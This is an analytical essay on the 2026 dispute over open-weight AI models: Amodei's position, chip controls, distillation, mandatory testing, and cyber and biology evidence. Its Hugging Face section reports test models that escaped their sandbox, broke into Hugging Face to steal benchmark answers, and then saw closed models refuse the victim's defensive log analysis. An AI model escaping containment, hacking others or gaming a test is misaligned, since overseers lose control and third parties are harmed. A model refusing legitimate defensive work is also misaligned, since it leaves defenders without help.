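| Targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful copying of closed models | Agrees, and counts this among his own proposals |
| Openness helps people develop safeguards | Denies that open weights necessarily make this easier |
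| Defenders need access to advanced AI | Denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers |

On the last two points, Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against the virus would take years, even with an effort as fast as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The example doesn't settle much about cybersecurity, where the signatories made their case for defenders.

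The word "necessarily" is Amodei's, whereas the signatories wrote that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test models, and that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers'. Someone could accept both statements and still think certain open releases would mostly help attackers. Amodei therefore rejected stronger claims than the letter makes, and a company that wanted to sign could have read the text more generously.

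The signatories also favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is harder to reconcile with Amodei's views, because he wants developers to test for dangers before anyone has been harmed, but he doesn't mention the phrase. Techdirt (2026) picks out the passage containing it as one Anthropic would not want to sign. In the same passage, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Anthropic is one of the few providers of those models, and Amodei does not answer the warning in his statement.

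### Why does he oppose a ban?

Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," and no public evidence contradicts him. An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies kept proposing such bans but, at least in PPC Land's account, did not identify the labs. Techdirt harshly criticizes Anthropic's motives but cites no instance of the company asking for a ban.

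At the end of the statement, Amodei narrows the denial, writing that Anthropic does not seek to ban open-weight models "as a category", which leaves room for blocking individual models. He similarly qualifies his praise for open models, calling them "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities.

His argument against a ban starts from two threats. He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about this, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

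Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims nobody intended. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But a ban on business use would not apply to the people he fears, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

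This reasoning works well for deliberate misuse, because a criminal abroad, or one at home with a downloaded copy, would ignore the ban. It works less well for alignment problems, which can cause harm without a bad actor. A legitimate company could give a badly aligned model access to its systems and lose control of it, much as OpenAI lost control of its own models in July. Keeping Chinese models out of American businesses would reduce that risk, but not the risk from equally faulty American models.

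Amodei also says that whether a model's weights are open is "irrelevant" to the first threat. That is plausible for Chinese models, which Beijing could probably obtain anyway, but less so for American ones. If Meta published a frontier model's weights, an authoritarian government could download them and adapt the model for surveillance. Amodei does not discuss this case, and his proposed tests would not cover it because they are for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

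### Chips and distillation

Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. China can produce only a limited number of advanced chips, so he concludes that it cannot overtake the United States without American chips.

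He supports chip controls mainly as an answer to the authoritarian threat. He says they also help indirectly with misuse, because they hold back models that US law cannot reach. He was already arguing for them before the dispute over the letter. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear technology to North Korea, according to Parekh in *AI*. Nvidia, whose chief executive became the letter's most visible promoter, has an obvious interest in avoiding such controls, but the letter takes no position on chip exports.

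The chip argument depends on the link between computing power and capability, which Amodei acknowledges distillation can weaken. Distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so a Chinese developer that copies Claude's outputs on a large scale can build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. His second measure is therefore a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of this practice in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

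Anthropic already bans accounts it catches distilling its models. In a footnote to the statement that PPC Land describes, the company concedes that it can often identify these accounts only after a lot of distillation has happened, and that the operators use many fake accounts. It concludes that no company can solve the problem alone.

Amodei asks for "policy interventions" without describing any. In June, Anthropic had suggested channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other. Such channels would do little harm to open models. The sanctions the administration was considering in July could do much more harm, by cutting off a Chinese developer's money and partners. Amodei does not make clear whether he would support them.

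Techdirt argues that if testing can catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation has no safety purpose and "only serves to kneecap cheaper competition". This overlooks that the two measures in Amodei's plan address different threats. He directs the crackdown at the authoritarian threat, and an American testing rule would not apply to a model that China trained in secret for its army.

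However, Amodei also writes that distillation can at most bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, not level with it or past it. By his own account, distillation alone cannot bring about the outcome he fears most. A crackdown would lengthen the American lead, which may be worth doing for military reasons, but it would also be worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

The British law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that because Anthropic sells its models to the US government, including for defence, its objection is to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands. The firm accepts that this objection may be correct as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument". The distinction is useful because two of Amodei's three measures are primarily about national power.

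### How would mandatory testing treat open weights?

The third measure is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Amodei proposes it to address misuse and misalignment. He does not want the government to decide in advance that open models are more dangerous, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make them safer.

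He does not define "sufficiently capable" in the statement. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, has a more detailed proposal. Its obligations would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 computational operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the Commerce Department's abandoned 2025 control on weights.
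- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish summaries of the results and, within six months of the law's enactment, engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants some way to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers several options. One would let a government agency fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, make it restrict models already in use.

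The framework has no separate rule for open weights, but its standard would probably be harder for open models to meet. Evaluators would judge the risk that models pose "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. Suppose two developers have models equally able to help someone make a biological weapon. One keeps its model closed, screens every request and suspends suspicious accounts, and an evaluator finds the remaining risk acceptable. The other wants to publish its model's weights. Users could then train away the model's refusals and nobody would screen their requests, so the evaluator would have to treat almost the full capability as remaining risk, and the model would fail the same standard.

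Mandatory testing could therefore work as a ban on the most capable open models. Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz had warned in April about such "bans in disguise". The label is only partly fair here. A developer could still publish a less dangerous model, or find a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. And if publishing a model makes it more dangerous, a test should account for that. But Amodei can truthfully deny wanting a ban on open-weight models while supporting a rule under which developers might publish few frontier models.

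A US testing law also could not bind Moonshot, whose model had prompted the dispute. Congress could bar American businesses from using untested Chinese models, but Amodei's objection to a ban would apply to that rule as well, since the bad actors are elsewhere. He accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese Communist Party "would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because they threaten China too. He gives no comparable reason to expect cooperation on cyberattacks, which states use against one another.

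### Would the costs fall on small developers?

Techdirt warns that compulsory testing can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage, leaving the market to a few providers. Mishcon de Reya agrees that a rich frontier lab could absorb the costs more easily than a small open-source team, but considers exemptions for smaller developers the right solution, as long as AI labs do not set the thresholds on their own.

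Amodei replied more fully in August, after the investor Gavin Baker and David Sacks criticised him on the *All-In* podcast. In a long post on X, he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs.

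The June thresholds support him. A startup that earned $50 million a year from AI and spent $200 million on research would be exempt, however much computing it used to train its model. This is a good answer to the worry about small developers' costs, but it weakens the safety case because the startup's model might be as dangerous as Anthropic's, and nobody would have to test it. The framework therefore covers less than the "all sufficiently capable models" in Amodei's July statement. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, suggesting that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense once dangerous models become cheaper to train.

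The exemptions also do little for small organisations that use open models without building them. A hospital that runs a Meta model depends on a developer too large to be exempt. If Meta had to withhold its next model, the hospital could not use it.

Sacks objected to having a regulator at all. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China. Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although he concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier. His comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it addresses Sacks's point about queues less well, because open weights have to be checked before release, while an inspector can close a bad restaurant after it opens.

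In the same exchange, Amodei said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing. He argued that open models only partly solve this because somebody still has to pay for the computing to train and run them. He favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. According to Kahn, Sacks summed up their disagreement differently, saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to leave in a few hands.

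### Does the position suit a seller of closed models?

Amodei admits that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, because Anthropic would have gained from one. But Anthropic would also gain from the measures he supports. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and testing would probably burden open models more than closed ones.

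The first two measures would mainly reduce the supply of strong Chinese models, which would be a serious loss for customers who rely on them. American and European developers can still buy chips legally and train open models without using fake accounts to copy Claude. Techdirt therefore goes too far in saying that Amodei opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible".

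Anthropic's lobbying in the autumn provides some further evidence about its motives. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would require independent evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) reports that the department could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

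In June, Anthropic had listed enforcement through the courts as one option, so that part was not a reversal. But it had also warned that developers might seek out lenient evaluators, and had suggested licensing or rating evaluators to prevent this. The October draft dropped such standards. Hashim concludes that business interests were outweighing the company's safety concerns.

If he is right, Anthropic was not trying to bury its competitors in compliance costs, as Sacks had suggested. A company with that aim would ask for strict evaluators and an agency that could easily refuse permission. The leaked draft would have been fairly cheap to comply with, and the government would have struggled to prove an "imminent" risk from unpublished weights. The draft fits better with the view of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules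 against Anthropic than of its failing to enforce them against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### How consistent has Amodei been?

Amodei writes that he has held these views for many years and that he and Anthropic have "consistently advocated" all three measures. His concern about the two threats predates the letter by at least six months. PPC Land traces both to *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of about 20,000 words published in January 2026, so he did not invent them to explain why Anthropic didn't sign.

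"Consistently" is a less accurate description of Anthropic's position on testing. In July 2025 the company proposed a federal framework requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices, according to PPC Land. By June 2026 he was calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models, similar to the regulator that inspects aircraft, The Decoder reports. The two proposals are compatible, but requiring developers to publish information is much less demanding than requiring their models to pass a test. Models had become considerably more capable in that year, which may explain the change.

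Critics could also point to a July 2025 podcast interview in which Amodei called open source a "red herring". According to Fortune (2025), his reason was that large language models are fundamentally opaque. People can see a model's weights without understanding what happens inside it, so they cannot build on each other's work as programmers do with open-source software. The Decoder reports that he also doubted that ideas from earlier technologies, such as commoditisation, applied to AI.

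The remark fits his later doubts about safeguards. If outsiders cannot understand the weights, publishing them does less to help people fix flaws than the letter's software analogy suggests. The remark also fits his view that a ban would target the wrong thing. He seems more positive about the economics in 2026, when he accepts that open weights widen access and add some competition. Opacity is also a problem for his own proposal, because testers who cannot understand a model's weights have to judge it by its behaviour and may miss a danger.

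### How isolated was Anthropic?

Axios described Anthropic as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and a judge blocked the blacklisting in March. On the day the letter appeared, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, claimed that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". The Next Web noted that Anthropic also stayed out of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched with 37 members.

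Anthropic's public warnings about AI had also set it apart. The Financial Times analysed official statements, articles and social media posts from 2026 and found that five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. Some critics thought these warnings had helped bring about the June order against Anthropic's models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

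None of this had obviously hurt Anthropic's business. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI's valuation, and large customers were still paying premium prices for Claude.

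## Do open weights make AI safer or more dangerous?

Whether open weights make AI safer depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, open-weight models have been useful to defenders, and by the autumn of 2026 they had not caused the disaster some people predicted, although they had made slow patching much riskier. The case for open release is weaker in biology, because defences take years to build and the people who build them are few enough to vet. The July 2026 letter and Amodei are each partly right about safeguards. Open weights help researchers invent them, but also make it possible to remove most safeguards that restrict users.

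### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in public products to measure the most they could do. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in one of its software tools and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke into its systems to get them.

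The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Most of the models' about 17,600 actions failed, but the models still reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform.

It is unclear how soon OpenAI noticed the activity. The company writes that its own security team discovered it. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and that employees began to see signs of the escape the following weekend. Both accounts can be true, but that would mean OpenAI had lost track of its models for more than a week.

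Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI tools helped to flag the attack. Closed models then refused much of the log analysis, before staff turned to GLM-5.2. Forlini identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face says the analysis would usually have taken days rather than hours.

### What the case supports

The episode is good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need capable models, and it shows that a hosted model can refuse to help them when they most need it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that his business depends on open models, but the refusals happened regardless of his interests.

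The signatories also warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This failure began inside a closed lab, and the victim seems to have realized something was wrong before the developer did. However, publishing the weights would not have prevented it, because a developer testing an open-weight model before release could have the same accident.

The important fact for Amodei's side is that the attacking models had their safeguards reduced. Anyone could do the same to an equally capable open-weight model, and some people would then use it to attack on purpose.

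Closed developers can avoid blocking defenders by verifying their identity. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a trusted access programme for cybersecurity work, but only after the attack. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that this is a general weakness of such programmes. Only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and the approved lists "cannot anticipate who will be attacked next". Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

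David Sacks wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". This is a marginal-risk argument, and it works for tasks on which the Chinese model is equally good, since an attacker whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.2. It doesn't work for tasks that only the stronger closed models can do, because refusing those still denies the attacker help.

One incident can't show which side gains more overall. The attacking models were closed, so the case doesn't show how often criminals use open ones. Nobody gave the same logs to a closed model with its refusals turned off, so GLM-5.2's advantage may have been only that it didn't refuse the task. Hugging Face also had AI engineers and spare hardware, which a hospital under attack would probably lack.

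### How capable was Kimi K3?

Direct tests provide better evidence about open models. On 23 July, the day before the letter, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI models for their governments, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such tasks.

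The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The evaluators give the model a known flaw and measure how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like on the target. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

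The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The evaluators gave K3 ten attempts.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

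A success rate of one in ten can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 88 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the defender. The estimate is also very rough, because one success in ten trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

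The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. The evaluators could also run only some of their usual tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

In another way, the comparison probably understates K3's relative usefulness to a criminal. The evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, which is sensible for measuring capability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So in August 2026 the American models were stronger, but they might refuse a criminal's request that K3 would attempt.

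Moonshot was already selling access to K3, so the two governments could test it and publish their findings four days before the weights came out. Some pre-release testing is therefore practical for a foreign open-weight model, at least when the developer offers a hosted version first. The testers had no power to delay the release, though, and nothing suggests that Moonshot considered delaying it.

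### How far behind are open models?

To measure the lag between open and closed models, evaluators find an earlier closed model that scored about the same as a new open one and count the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 fairly short cybersecurity tasks, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

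The research group Epoch AI has published similar comparisons. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index of general capability, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses one for cybersecurity. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models*, covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

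| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
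| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The smallest figures are less trustworthy because results differ between public and private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, and open-model developers may do this more. A single benchmark can mislead in the same way. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, and it was still more than half a year behind on Lee and Barry's broader index.

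A lag in months also does not measure how much more the closed models can do. If closed models improve faster, the same six-month lag means a larger gap in ability. This seems to have happened in 2026. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every attempt. The two newer models, also with their safeguards disabled, succeeded in every run they completed.

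The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, much as it gives governments what the NTIA called a "policymaking runway." Companies with access to the best closed model can find and fix flaws before anyone can look for them with an unrestricted model of similar ability.

Mozilla, which signed both letters, used this time well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla classed 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. It then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained early access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

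This is some of the clearest evidence that AI can help defenders more than attackers, but it came from closed models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview on the day it gave Mozilla access, attackers could have started searching for the same 423 bugs when Mozilla did. Mozilla would have had to fix them all before anyone exploited one.

### Does broad access favour attackers or defenders in cybersecurity?

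A head start helps only if the fixes reach users in time. Firefox is open source, so its developers' fixes become public before most people have the updated browser. An attacker can study a fix, work out the flaw it corrects and attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to require scarce expertise, which gave users some protection.

AI has removed much of that protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them by itself. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. An open-weight model can now do similar work. In an October 2026 experiment summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

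Defenders can respond by shortening the delay. A browser maker whose product updates itself can do a lot in a few weeks, but a factory controller or hospital scanner may go unpatched for years, and its owner may not know a fix exists. Whether broad access helps a defender therefore depends more on how quickly that defender can install a patch than on the model.

Low prices favour whoever has to make the most attempts. UK AISI estimated that one full run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices let a small company check its own systems more often. They also let an attacker try many companies and break into the weakest, while each company has to keep out every attacker.

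Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter *Interconnects AI* signed the letter, argued in the autumn that critics had exaggerated the danger. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By his estimate, GLM-5.3 was similarly capable, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed.

A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He rightly notes that a criminal using the Firefox attack would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, so finding a flaw is only one of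 several steps. The disclosures are also ambiguous evidence, because a flaw that somebody reports and fixes is a success for defenders.

His comparison with Mythos Preview is weaker. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models when Z.ai announced it in August, it matched the closed models of January or February. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and UK AISI counts it among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed. By that estimate, no open model had yet reached Mythos's level, and a quiet September showed only that the world could cope with less capable open models.

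Z.ai itself treated the risk as real. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Two weeks is enough for partners to find some flaws, but probably not for most of the world to install the fixes. Still, Z.ai showed that an open-weight developer can give defenders a head start before publishing the weights.

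Staged release, which the letter's signatories do not discuss, fits the cybersecurity evidence better than immediate publication or permanent secrecy. Defenders who aren't on anyone's approved list, such as Hugging Face in July, benefit from open models, but they would benefit more if the makers of the software they rely on had spent several months fixing it before the models were released.

### Why is biology different?

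A software company can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days, at almost no cost per copy. Protecting people from a new virus means designing a vaccine, testing it on volunteers, manufacturing doses and injecting them, which Amodei expects to take several years at best. A six-month lag, which was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of bugs, would therefore leave most people unprotected against a new virus.

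Anyone with an internet connection may have to respond to a cyberattack, so ORF Middle East's objection to approved lists is strong in cybersecurity. Far fewer organisations defend against biological threats by developing vaccines or tracking outbreaks, and governments already know who most of them are. A closed developer could vet these organisations in advance and give them a model with fewer restrictions. Open release would still help biologists in poor countries or small laboratories, but much less than it helps defenders in cybersecurity.

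A model that is good at hacking can carry out an attack itself, but a biological attacker using a model that knows a lot of virology still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Most tests measure what a model knows or can explain, so a high score may overstate the danger. Amodei's pandemic example assumes that these obstacles shrink, and he presents it as a worry rather than a finding.

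The NTIA saw little added danger in this field in 2024, but developers soon became less confident. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

Open-weight models have since overtaken Opus 4 in general ability. On the index that Edwards and Emberson use, Opus 4 scores 143 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. Anyone can now download models that are more capable overall than the one Anthropic thought needed extra protection, and their developers cannot enforce such protection. However, a general score doesn't measure biological knowledge, and Anthropic's decision was a precaution. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared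 it with.

The evidence supports treating the two fields differently, because a mistake in biology could kill a great many people before anyone could correct it, and open release helps defenders less in biology. The evidence does not establish that any open-weight model has made a biological attack likely.

### Can safeguards survive open release?

Some safeguards protect the user, while others restrain the user. Resistance to hijacking protects the user. In a hijacking, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of another person's AI agent. The agent's owner wants this safeguard and has no reason to remove it, so outsiders who improve it in an open model can expect others to adopt their work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and similar attacks than other Chinese open models it had tested.

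Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. The claim is easy to accept for safeguards of this kind but much harder for refusals, which exist to stop users from doing things they want to do.

UK AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work, requires access to weights. This supports the letter's claim that openness helps people develop safeguards. But much of this research can use models well below the frontier, so it doesn't show that developers should publish the weights of their most dangerous models. The main drawback of using smaller models is that a method that works on them may fail on a large one.

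Users can train refusals away, and UK AISI's tests of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards" anyway. Developers should therefore assume that refusals will disappear once the weights are published, and ask what the model could do without them.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the modified gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "high" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, the modified gpt-oss may have slightly increased the capabilities available in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI cited these results as part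 of its reason for releasing the models.

The method is a good model for the pre-release testing Amodei wants because it measures the risk of the weights rather than how the model behaves as shipped. But the reassuring result is dated, and each new model would need its own test. On Edwards and Emberson's index, Kimi K2.6 scores 152, above both gpt-oss (141) and o3 (147), the closed model OpenAI used as its safety benchmark.

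A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

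The work also helps the letter's side of the argument. EleutherAI, which is committed to open models and signed both letters, worked with UK AISI and others to develop one of the most promising safeguards for such models.

Filtering has two important limits. First, the filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool, so a determined user with the right documents could recover some of the lost ability. Second, filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can be an excellent assistant for most purposes without knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but training a model to repair software also gives it much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

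Filtering also requires developers to find the dangerous text among an enormous amount of harmless text, and they will miss some. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic tried another method. During training, they confined what a model learned about a chosen subject to a dedicated part of its weights, which they could then delete. They tested this by removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did when a standard method had removed it from a finished model.

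In his statement, Amodei mentions newer research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies". The name suggests a similar idea, but he gives no results. Such a method could be commercially attractive as well as safer, because a developer could train one model, offer the complete version to vetted biologists through a hosted service, and publish the weights without the dangerous part.

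These methods work only if the developer uses them before publishing the model, because outsiders who later make a safer version cannot withdraw the original.

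## When is distillation legitimate, and when is it theft?

Nobody in this dispute objects when a developer distils its own model, or one whose licence allows it. The July 2026 letter's signatories, the White House and Anthropic all object when a company secretly harvests a closed model's answers through fake accounts. They have not settled the cases in between, such as an American startup that pays for Claude under its own name and, in breach of Anthropic's terms, trains a model on the answers. The US government says Moonshot used secret harvesting to build Kimi K3. Anthropic has given fairly specific reasons to believe Moonshot collected a lot of Claude's output, but nobody has published evidence that K3 depends on Fable.

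### Why a letter about open weights defends distillation

Willison calls the defence of distillation the letter's "one surprising note". The signatories ask policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation", and say that distillation belongs to a long tradition of improving on existing technology. They concede that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns".

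The passage is less surprising given how people make small models. The hospital from earlier sections could have a large open-weight model summarise 100,000 old patient notes, have staff check a sample, and train a small model on the summaries. The small model might do this one job nearly as well and run on a single chip. A carelessly worded law against training on another model's outputs would forbid this.

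Distillation also matters to American companies that compete with the closed labs. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that an American developer can legally learn from a Chinese open model, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5, while doing the same with GPT or Claude is prohibited. If the accusations against the Chinese labs are true, some of Claude's abilities reach American developers through Chinese models. Sanctions on those labs, which the White House had raised as a possibility two days before the letter appeared, could close this route.

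### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the choices of a "teacher":

1. The developer collects prompts covering the skills it wants.
2. The teacher answers them, and the developer saves the answers, along with the teacher's probabilities if it can see them.
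3. The student reads each prompt and answer, and gives its own probabilities for every next token.
4. A formula called a loss measures how far the student is from the teacher.
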